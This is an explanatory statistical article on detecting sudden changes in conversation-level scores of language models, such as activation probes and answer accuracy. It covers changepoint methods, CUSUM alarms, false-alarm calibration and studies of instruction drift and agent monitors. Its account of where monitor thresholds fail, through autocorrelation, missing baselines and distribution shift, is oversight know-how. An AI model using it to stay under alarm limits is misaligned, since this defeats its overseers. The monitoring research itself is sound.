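The scores are strong evidence that something changed, but the timing is fairly uncertain. Averaging over the levels also penalizes a model with two levels, because such a model spreads its predictions over more possible series and so gives each a lower probability.

### Why carry-over looks like jumps

Both calculations assumed independent noise. With carry-over, a run of high scores followed by a run of low ones is common even when the underlying level never changes. *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) warns that positive autocorrelation is easily mistaken for shifts in the mean.

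The usual way of estimating the noise makes this worse. Many detectors estimate it from the differences between neighbouring scores, but carry-over keeps those differences small, so the estimate is only 1 − r times the true variance. In ten-turn series without any change, testing only a split in the middle against the penalty of 4.6 gives a false changepoint in 3% of series if the scores are independent, 26% if the carry-over is 0.5, and 48% if it is 0.8 (own calculation). Searching all nine positions produces even more false changepoints.

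A real jump can also look like autocorrelation. A jump of two standard deviations in the middle of a long series of independent scores raises the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0 to about 0.5 (own calculation). A researcher who estimates the carry-over from the same series and corrects for it may therefore miss the jump. *Segmentation and Estimation of Change-point Models* (2016) reports that, in preliminary tests, corrections for autocorrelation could control false positives but lost much of their power because changepoints biased the autocorrelation estimates.

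### Methods for autocorrelated noise

The simplest remedy is to increase the penalty. Multiplying it by (1 + r)/(1 − r), the factor by which a carry-over of r inflates the variance of a long average, raises it from 4.6 to 13.8 when r = 0.5. The change in conversation 3 would still be detected, because it lowers the cost by 15.8, which is more than the new penalty.

Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, put the dependence into the cost itself. Their method, DeCAFS, assumes that the level may wander a little between jumps, as a random walk, and that the noise around it is AR(1). With y(t) for the score and μ(t) for the level, it adds up the terms

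[μ(t) − μ(t−1)]² / σ_w² and [(y(t) − μ(t)) − φ·(y(t−1) − μ(t−1))]² / σ_e²

over all turns, where φ is the carry-over, σ_w² the variance of the wandering and σ_e² that of the new noise. At a changepoint, the method pays the fixed penalty β in place of the first term. Small movements of the level are therefore cheap, and only a large one is worth the penalty. The second term charges each score only for what the previous one doesn't predict.

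Applying the second term alone to conversation 3, with a carry-over of 0.5 and the same overall noise, makes the location of the change less certain. A change after turn 6 now lowers the cost by 9.0, still more than the penalty. But a change after turn 4 lowers it by 8.6 and one after turn 7 by 7.7 (own calculation), so all three locations fit the scores almost equally well.

Romano and colleagues compared methods on simulated series, counting a detected change as correct if it fell within two observations of a true one. A method that assumes independent noise, run with an inflated penalty, did surprisingly well when the carry-over was at most 0.5. Above that, DeCAFS was the most accurate, except in series without any change, where a rival method for AR(1) noise did better because it rarely detected one.

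*Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* (Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2020) describes another method, WCM.gSa, which ranks possible changepoints by how strongly the averages before and after them differ. It looks for large gaps in this ranking, since true jumps should be much larger than chance fluctuations. It then starts from the largest plausible set of changepoints, fits an autoregressive model, and drops changepoints that improve the fit too little.

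They tested four methods on 1,000 simulated series of 2,000 points each, with a carry-over of 0.9:

| Method | Reports a change when there is none | Finds the right number when there are 15 |
|---|---|---|
| WCM.gSa | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| DeCAFS | 56.5% | 75.5% |
| SNCP | 25.8% | 0.3% |
| DepSMUCE | 93.6% | 1.0% |

All four methods allow for autocorrelation, and the AR(1) assumption of DeCAFS was correct for these series. The method that never reported a false changepoint often missed real ones. The method that most often found the right number of changepoints also reported at least one in more than half of the series that had none.

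The choice of method also matters on real data. In twenty years of daily nitrogen dioxide readings from a London road, DepSMUCE found four changes, WCM.gSa eight and DeCAFS fourteen. All three detected changes in early 2003, when London fitted buses with filters that raised nitrogen dioxide emissions; in October 2018; and on 18 March 2020, five days before the national lockdown.

A ten-turn conversation is much too short for these methods. In its simulations, DeCAFS estimated the noise from differences between points up to 15 steps apart. A better plan is to estimate the carry-over from many conversations together, then run the detector on neutral conversations of the same length and raise the penalty until it detects a change in only 5% of them.

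### When jumps average to a ramp

Researchers often look at the average over conversations because single trajectories are noisy. But the average can hide every jump. Suppose each conversation's score jumps from 0 to 1 once, after any of the first nine turns with equal probability. The average then rises in a perfectly straight line (own calculation):

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
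| Average score | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation between conversations | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The average score reaches 0.44 even though no single conversation has that score. The averaged trajectories that Lu and colleagues plotted for therapy-like conversations could therefore come from smooth drift in every conversation or from one sudden drop at a different turn in each. The average can even change gradually when no conversation's score changes, if the high-scoring conversations end early.

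The second row of the table helps tell these cases apart. If every conversation rose along the same line, the spread would stay at zero, apart from noise. If conversations rose at different speeds, the spread would keep growing to the end. With jumps to a common level, the spread peaks halfway and shrinks again, and a histogram of scores at turn 5 has two humps.

Shifting each trajectory so that its estimated jump falls at time zero, and then averaging, produces a sharp step even when the scores are pure noise. In ten independent scores, the largest rise from one turn to the next averages a little over two standard deviations (own calculation), and the alignment puts all of these chance rises at time zero.

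### The dispute over stepping neurons

Neuroscientists have argued for a decade about whether firing rates change gradually or suddenly during a decision. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, neurons in a region called LIP seem to raise or lower their firing rate gradually, and many researchers took this as a sign that the brain was adding up evidence. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) pointed out that these ramps appear only in averages over trials. They fitted two models to single trials from 40 neurons, one in which the firing rate drifts noisily until it reaches a bound and another in which it steps up or down once, at a random time.

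The stepping model fit 31 of the 40 neurons better than the ramping model did, on a measure that penalises flexible models. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. The models differed little in how well they explained average firing rates, with the stepping model accounting for 94% of the variance and the ramping model for 78%. They differed much more on the variance between trials, where the stepping model had an R² of 0.40 and the ramping model −0.49, which is worse than predicting a constant.

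Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, argued that the model comparison was unfair because the stepping model could place its step at any time, while the ramping model had to start its ramp at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey weighed evidence for only 70 to 310 milliseconds of trials lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a short ramp could have begun at different times on different trials. They also noted that in Latimer and colleagues' simulations, the analysis could find evidence for stepping in data generated by a ramping process.

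In *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016), Latimer and colleagues replied that stepping still described most of the neurons better than the standard ramping model did. Both sides can be right, because this comparison did not include a ramp with a flexible start.

Later results from single series were still ambiguous. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* classified about half of its single trials as ramps and half as steps, so it had to argue for ramps from other evidence. Recording more neurons at once helped more than improving models of one neuron. According to Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons gave further evidence for gradual accumulation. *A neural mechanism for terminating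 decisions* recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons per session, along with neurons in a second region, and found that the two regions had similar averages but different dynamics on single trials. Gradual and sudden change can also occur together. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* uses a model in which evidence builds up gradually until it reaches a bound, and the neurons then switch to a different regime.

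Gradual drift and sudden change are harder to tell apart in a ten-turn conversation than in recordings from a single neuron, because one score per turn gives only ten points. But a researcher with access to the model can get more measurements. Scoring every token around a suspected jump shows whether the change happened within one sentence or over three replies. Rerunning the conversation from just before the jump shows whether the jump happens again at the same turn.

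### Twenty-six dialogues with Llama

A student concluded from an exploratory experiment, posted online, that language models "snap" rather than drift. The student ran 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B, of which 14 tested an instruction never to use contractions and 12 tested safety instructions, and recorded activations every five turns up to turn 30. The model broke its instruction in 21 dialogues, and the student classified 20 of these failures as sharp transitions, most often around turn 10.

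Readings taken five turns apart can't distinguish gradual drift from sudden change. If a score moves steadily to a new level over three turns, there is a 60% chance that no reading falls during the move, so the change will look like a jump (own calculation). Failures to follow an instruction also look abrupt because each turn either breaks the instruction or doesn't. If a model told not to use contractions had a constant 10% chance of using one each turn, it would comply for a while and then fail abruptly in every dialogue, even though nothing inside it had changed. Half of the first failures would come by turn 7 (own calculation).

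In the same experiment, two of the model's 80 layers reportedly predicted with 85.7% accuracy whether a dialogue would fail, and a group of late layers did so with 71.4% accuracy as early as turn 5. All 12 safety dialogues failed, so only the 14 contraction dialogues can test a prediction. The two percentages match 12 and 10 correct answers out of 14. Nine of the 14 dialogues failed, so always guessing "failure" would get 9 right, one fewer than the turn-5 prediction.

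Twelve out of 14 is weaker evidence than it seems, because those layers were the best of 80. A layer whose answers were no better than coin tosses would get 12 or more right with a probability of 0.65%. Among 80 such layers, if they were independent, at least one would do so 40% of the time (own calculation). Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, which lowers that chance, but choosing a pair of layers raises it because there are 3,160 possible pairs.

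The direction from compliant to non-compliant activations was also similar in the two tasks, with a similarity of 0.86. This may reflect a shared mechanism of failure. But non-compliant readings tend to come later in a dialogue, so both directions probably contain whatever changes with turn position and context length. Comparing failed and intact dialogues at the same turn would reduce this problem.

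The student acknowledges most of the limits: the sample is small, it covers only one model family, there were no experiments on causes, and the results are hypotheses to test. The experiment also did not find the rise in variance before failures that some theories of tipping points predict.

### Changepoints in single replies and in agent populations

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for sudden changes within single replies by GPT-3.5, now an old model. At each token of a reply, they sampled many continuations, including some from likely alternative tokens, to estimate the probability of each final answer at that point. They then measured how far these probabilities were from their starting values at each token, and fitted the resulting series with a Bayesian model of straight segments separated by breaks. They counted a Bayes factor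 above 9 as evidence for at least one changepoint. In one example, the probabilities favoured the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, until token 34, then shifted abruptly to a wrong one, Mia Sara.

In this design, each point in the series comes from fresh samples, so the sampling errors at neighbouring tokens are independent. The probabilities themselves can still be correlated across tokens, because each token shifts them a little and the shifts accumulate. Fitting straight segments may then produce a changepoint where many small shifts have added up. The evidence for the collapse at token 34 is more convincing than a Bayes factor alone, because the researchers could see what the model would have answered on either side of it.

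Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, applied PELT to a whole population of agents. The program sampled posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, about every six hours for two months. One series measured how similar the posts in a sample were to one another, and another how far the average post had moved since the previous sample. Kopteva removed a straight-line trend from each series, ran PELT, and repeated the search with a lower and a higher penalty:

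| Number of changepoints | Lower penalty | Chosen penalty | Higher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 22 | 12 | 5 |
| Movement since last sample | 17 | 5 | 3 |

The number of changepoints depends so strongly on the penalty that no single count means much. Kopteva therefore calls the changepoints candidate boundaries, and would accept one as a real transition only if another measure changed too and there were several samples on each side of the boundary.

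Kopteva takes the larger number of changepoints for similarity as a sign that its behaviour changes more often, but carry-over could also explain it. The paper's estimates of how quickly past values stop affecting each series imply a carry-over of about 0.57 for similarity and 0.30 for movement (own calculation), and PELT did not correct for carry-over in either series. More carry-over leads to more false changepoints, although real jumps would also raise the estimated carry-over.

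The changepoints that remained under the higher penalty are better candidates. Each of the three in the movement series falls within two days of one in the similarity series. Three random dates would all do so about 5% of the time (own calculation). But both measures come from the same posts, so a burst of near-identical messages could shift both at once. The word frequencies Kopteva also recorded would be a more independent check.

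### Dating an onset

Many studies date a change by testing each turn separately and reporting the first one with a significant difference. Suppose one group of conversations contains an upsetting message and another doesn't, and the gap between their average scores grows by 0.05 per turn from turn 1 on. With a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the apparent onset depends on the size of the study (own calculation):

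| Conversations per group | 25 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest significant gap | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| First turn with an expected gap that large | None of the ten | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The true onset is the same in all four studies. The first significant turn only marks where the gap became large enough for that study to detect. It can also come too early by chance, because each of the ten tests could give a false positive. And if turn 5 just misses significance and turn 6 just reaches it, the two gaps may be nearly equal, so there is no evidence of a change between them.

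A better approach is to estimate the turn where the change happened with an interval. For conversation 3, the smallest set of positions with at least 95% of the Bayesian probability runs from turn 4 to turn 7, assuming independent noise. The set would be wider if noise carried over from one turn to the next.

A researcher who expects all conversations to change at the same turn, for example because they follow one script, can fit a single changepoint to all of them and use the conversation-level bootstrap to get a 95% interval for it. Refitting the changepoint to each resample of whole conversations gives a best turn, and the middle 95% of these turns form the interval.

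If conversations change at different turns, the turn can itself be a random effect. Lock, Kohli and Bose (2017), in *Detecting Multiple Random Changepoints in Bayesian Piecewise Growth Mixture Models*, describe such a model for people whose growth or learning speeds up or slows down. With one changepoint, and leaving out the noise, it is

y(i,t) = β₀(i) + β₁(i)·t + β₂(i)·max(0, t − λ(i))

where λ(i) is the time at which person i's slope changes, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the model estimates. The formula describes bends, so a study of jumps would replace the last term with a step. It also assumes independent noise, so carry-over remains a problem.

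Averaging the estimated changepoints from many conversations can locate the typical change much more precisely than an estimate from a single conversation. If the true changepoints vary with a standard deviation of 2 turns, and each conversation's estimate has an error of 1.5 turns, the average over 100 conversations has a standard error of 0.25 turns (own calculation). That holds only if the errors average to zero and every conversation really contains a jump, because a search for the best changepoint will return one even when the scores are flat.

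## Raising an alarm while the conversation is running

A changepoint search works on a finished series, while a monitor that runs during the conversation has to decide at every turn whether to raise an alarm, using only the scores so far. It can't withdraw an alarm if later scores return to normal. Each turn also adds another chance of a false alarm, so a rule that rarely raises one at any given turn can still do so in many conversations.

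Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes such a monitor by its alarm time, the first turn t at which

W(t) > b

The statistic W(t) uses only information up to turn t. The designer chooses the limit b to control false alarms under a reference regime, a period or set of conversations in which nothing is wrong.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up deviations from a reference level. To watch for a fall in happiness, let z(t) be the number of standard deviations by which the score at turn t lies below the reference. The detector updates its sum by

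C(t) = max[0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k], with C(0) = 0

and raises an alarm when C(t) exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k at every turn pulls the sum down while scores are normal. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the detector should find, and explains that the reset to zero discards old evidence that all was well. Without it, a long cheerful opening would build up credit that a later drop first had to use up.

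Take conversation 3 again, with a reference level of 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.5, k = 0.5 and h = 5 (own calculation):

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| z(t) | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| C(t) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

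The alarm comes at turn 9, the third reply after the drop. A limit of 4 would have raised it at turn 8, but would also cause more false alarms.

Engineers usually measure how often a chart gives false alarms by its average run length, the average number of observations before one occurs. For these settings, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average run length of 465 observations when the chart is used to detect both rises and falls. At most about 2% of harmless ten-turn conversations would trigger an alarm (own calculation). These figures hold only if the scores are independent.

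### Per turn and per conversation

Users and reviewers mostly care about false alarms per conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how far this rate can be from the rate per turn. If a harmless turn triggers an alarm with probability p, and the n turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If false alarms are independent across turns, a 5% false-alarm rate per turn gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm in ten turns and a 64.2% chance in twenty. Without independence, a researcher who knows only the rate per turn, p, can conclude only that the rate per conversation of n turns is between p and np.

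The effect of dependence varies with the detector. The table compares an alarm on any single score past a 5% limit with the cumulative sum at h = 5. For the sum, it gives only the chance that all ten turns added together exceed the limit, so the full false-alarm rate is somewhat higher in most rows (own calculation):

| Dependence between the ten turns | Any single score passes its limit | Ten-turn sum passes its limit |
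|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.08% |
| Carry-over 0.5 | 33% | 2.5% |
| Offset 40%, carry-over 0.5 | 24% | 9% |
| All ten scores identical | 5% | 16% |

With the single-score rule, 5% of turns trigger an alarm in every row, or 50 false alarms in 100 conversations. Dependence only groups these alarms into fewer conversations. With the example table's mix of offset and carry-over, they fall in 24 conversations, about two in each. Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003), in *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts*, found the same for industrial charts that react to single observations. A limit of three standard deviations gives an average of one false alarm per 370 independent observations. With a carry-over of 0.9, false alarms become rarer, and a limit of 2.71 standard deviations is enough for the same average.

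A cumulative sum is affected in the opposite way because it relies on chance deviations cancelling out. Ten independent deviations have a sum with a standard deviation of 3.2. With a carry-over of 0.5, low scores tend to follow low scores, and the standard deviation rises to 5.1. Chin and Apley (2008) write in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods* that positive autocorrelation usually makes limits calculated for independent data too narrow.

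Raising the limit h restores the false-alarm rate but makes the detector less sensitive. h would have to rise from 5 to about 11 to bring the 2.5% in the table back to 0.08% (own calculation). The sum in conversation 3 reaches only 8.0, so the detector would not raise an alarm there.

### Choosing the limit from harmless conversations

Since conversations are short, a limit on the false-alarm rate per conversation is more useful than an average run length. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes how to set this limit for sequences of fixed length. The method is to simulate many sequences in which nothing changes, run the cumulative sum on each without an alarm threshold, and record its maximum. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold h is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed.

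As with the changepoint penalty, a researcher can use real harmless conversations instead of simulations. Each conversation supplies one maximum, which already reflects that conversation's offset and carry-over, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate either. However, this method requires many conversations.

Gao asks how many independent harmless cases are needed to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m harmless cases. If the true false-alarm rate were above 5%, the chance that all m cases stayed at or below the threshold would be less than 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. For a 10% limit, 29 cases are enough. Each conversation counts as one case here, even if it has ten turns. With 100 cases, the threshold can be lowered to the second-highest score.

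Certification also assumes that later cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In one of Gao's tests, on monitors for language-model agents, each case was a task that the agent attempted ten times. Thresholds certified for a 10% false-alarm rate on 100 harmless cases gave false alarms in 14 of 75 new harmless cases (18.7%) with one monitor and 15 of 75 (20.0%) with each of two others. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred only 0.17% of the time. More calibration cases of the same kind would not have fixed the problem.

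### Şenol's hundred-turn dialogues

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether detectors could give early warning of a decline over a long conversation. The series are answer-quality scores, not activations, but they pose the same statistical problem.

In each of the 100 turns, a user reports events, such as a delivery to a warehouse or an expense, and asks a question about the current state. A program computes the exact answer. Before the main run, Şenol calibrated question difficulty separately for three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model then went through 30 dialogues. The difficulty stayed the same in 12 of them and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18.

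Every dialogue ran in two versions. In one, the model received the full history, including its own earlier replies. In the other, it received only the new message and a correct summary of the current state.

| Accuracy with full history | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

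Harder questions can't explain the fall. In the dialogues that stayed easy, accuracy over the last 80 turns was 0.10 to 0.14 with the history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary. The summary shortens the context, removes the model's earlier replies and corrects its errors, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes matters most. Current models may also lose much less accuracy, since even the hardest available questions were too easy for the calibration with Gemma 4 31B.

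A deployed system has no answer key, so Şenol also tracked signals that don't need one. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated replies to one message rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell sharply. Coherence, the absence of contradictions within a reply, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model with the wrong count of a warehouse's stock can still reason consistently from that count, so an alarm for falling quality would not go off.

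The main detectors used averages over the last 20 turns. Şenol set their thresholds so that at most 5% of stationary dialogues, those of constant difficulty, would trigger an alarm, and counted a scheduled change as detected if an alarm came within 33 turns of it. With the full history, no threshold for accuracy met the 5% target in most configurations, because accuracy had collapsed in the stationary dialogues too. Detectors using the other signals caught at most 11% of the changes.

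The summary version has no such collapse, so only the scheduled changes remain. Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models:

| | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy, changes detected | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Coherence rule, alarms with a change | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Coherence rule, alarms without a change | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

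For Gemma, the coherence rule did better than chance, since a difference as large as 16 of 18 against 3 of 12 would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time (own calculation). But it gave false alarms in a quarter of the stationary dialogues.

These detectors could not respond before turn 40, and the first scheduled change often came at turn 34. Şenol therefore tried a cumulative sum of the raw values, with turns 1 to 30 as the reference. On accuracy, it detected 13, 14 and 15 of the 18 changes in GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemma respectively, but it also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 stationary dialogues with Llama. On coherence, it detected only 5, 5 and 8 changes, and in Llama and Gemma it usually reacted later than the accuracy detector, which it was meant to improve on.

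### How large a drop must be

Some of these failures come from the shortness of a single conversation. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a test on one 20-turn average can detect 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate:

δ ≥ (1.645·σ₀ + 0.842·σ₁) / √(20m)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of single right-or-wrong answers before and after the drop, and m is the number of dialogues averaged together. Starting from an accuracy of 0.8, the smallest detectable drop is 0.24 with one dialogue and 0.10 with six. Allowing for 67 looks at the series raises these to 0.38 and 0.15. This allowance is stricter than necessary because neighbouring averages share most of their turns. However, the formula assumes independent answers, and positive dependence makes drops harder to detect.

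A simulation of the actual detectors gave a less favourable result. With one dialogue, they reached 80% detection within 33 turns only when accuracy fell by about 0.5, but the scheduled changes lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3. With six dialogues combined, they could detect a drop of 0.2 at the same rate, and with 18 dialogues, a drop of 0.1.

Şenol then combined the real dialogues in groups of six, and a cumulative sum on accuracy detected every type of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. It also gave a false alarm in one of the four stationary groups. Even two groups without an alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 78%, so the result is no more than promising. Pooling works only if the dialogues change at the same turn, which is realistic for a fixed script or a faulty model update but not for one user's conversation that goes wrong on its own.

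The limit still applies to activation scores, even though they are continuous. If the noise is independent, the reference is known and the scores are tested only once, a test on the five turns after a change can detect a shift of 1.1 standard deviations 80% of the time (own calculation). Detecting smaller shifts that reliably requires more turns or less noise.

### No clean beginning

The decline in Şenol's dialogues began at turn 1, before any detector could establish a baseline. For GPT-4o-mini with the full history, accuracy averages about 0.26 over turns 1 to 30. A detector that uses this average as its baseline measures a later fall of 0.17, but the actual fall from the first five turns was 0.52 (own calculation).

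Using the start of a series as its reference is nonetheless common. *PersonaDrift* (2025), a benchmark for monitoring dementia through language, compares each simulated user's tone with the average of that user's first ten responses. This suits a person followed over many conversations, but a ten-turn chat would end before monitoring began. A reference from three turns is available sooner but is noisy. With k = 0.5 and independent noise, its error would make the sum climb steadily in 19% of harmless conversations (own calculation).

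Activation scores can also change before a reference is complete. In the conversations that Martorell and Bianchi collected, much of the change came between the first and second replies. Lu and colleagues found that some therapy and philosophy conversations started low on their second direction rather than falling later. A detector that uses each conversation's own opening as the reference would treat those low values as normal.

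### References from other conversations

The alternative is to compare the conversation with others. *Univariate dynamic screening system* proposes this for people whom doctors measure repeatedly, and raises a signal when someone's pattern departs from that of well-functioning individuals. For activation scores, the neutral conversations used earlier to estimate position trends can supply an average m(t) and a standard deviation d(t) at every turn. The detector then adds up

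z(c,t) = [m(t) − s(c,t)] / d(t)

This handles a low start and a trend that harmless conversations share. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) uses a similar time-varying baseline and sets its limits by resampling blocks of consecutive values, to preserve their autocorrelation. In short chats, the block can be the whole conversation.

Lasting differences between conversations can still cause false alarms. If offsets account for 40% of the variance, 21% of harmless conversations have an offset more than 0.5 standard deviations below average, and their sums will tend to climb from the first turn (own calculation). Lasting differences can also hide a real change in a conversation that starts high. *A comparison of methods to generate adaptive reference ranges in longitudinal monitoring* warns of this for medical tests whose results vary much less within a person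 than between people. If offsets account for 90% of the variance and a conversation starts one standard deviation above average, a fall to the average is more than three times the conversation's usual variation (own calculation), yet every score looks normal compared with other conversations.

Above all, the reference conversations must be free of the problem the alarm is meant to detect. Şenol's stationary dialogues with full history could have supplied an accurate baseline for every turn, but that baseline would have included the collapse and made it look normal.

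### Predicting each score from the past

A third approach gives the detector only what the earlier scores fail to predict. For an AR(1) series, with both scores measured as deviations from the baseline, the remainder is

e(t) = z(t) − r·z(t−1)

These remainders are independent if the model is right, so the usual limits apply. For conversation 3 with r = 0.5, dividing e(t) by its own standard deviation and adding up as before gives (own calculation):

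| Turn | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(t) from scores | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| C(t) from remainders | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The alarm now comes at turn 10, one turn later than before. This is still better than widening the limit to 11, which would have missed the change.

How well this works depends on the kind of change. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, show that carry-over makes no difference if something adds a constant push at every turn, because each remainder contains the full push, as it would in independent data. If the level jumps once instead, only the first remainder contains the whole jump. Mulder and colleagues show that later remainders contain a share of 1 − r, or a tenth of the jump when r = 0.9, because each prediction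 already includes the previous low score.

Chin and Apley call this forecast recovery and compare detectors tuned to give one false alarm per 500 observations. With a moving average of the remainders, a lasting shift of 1.5 times the noise's standard deviation took 5.5 observations to detect without autocorrelation and 130 with an autocorrelation of 0.9. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because at 0.9 the shift is only about 0.65 of the series' own standard deviation (own calculation), and such a series often moves that far without a lasting shift.

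A researcher can combine the approaches by subtracting the neutral average at each turn, predicting the result from earlier scores, and setting the alarm limit from separate neutral conversations processed the same way. The predictor can also learn the conversation's lasting offset from its first turns, which prevents many false alarms in conversations that are simply gloomy. But it will then treat damage present from turn 1 as part of the offset.

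The scores alone can't separate those two cases. Şenol suggests asking the model the same question again without the history and comparing the answers. For activations, the equivalent is the deletion test described earlier, which gives a reference even at turn 2. The test requires an extra pass through the model for every turn checked. Because it also shortens the context, the differences need their own baseline from neutral conversations.
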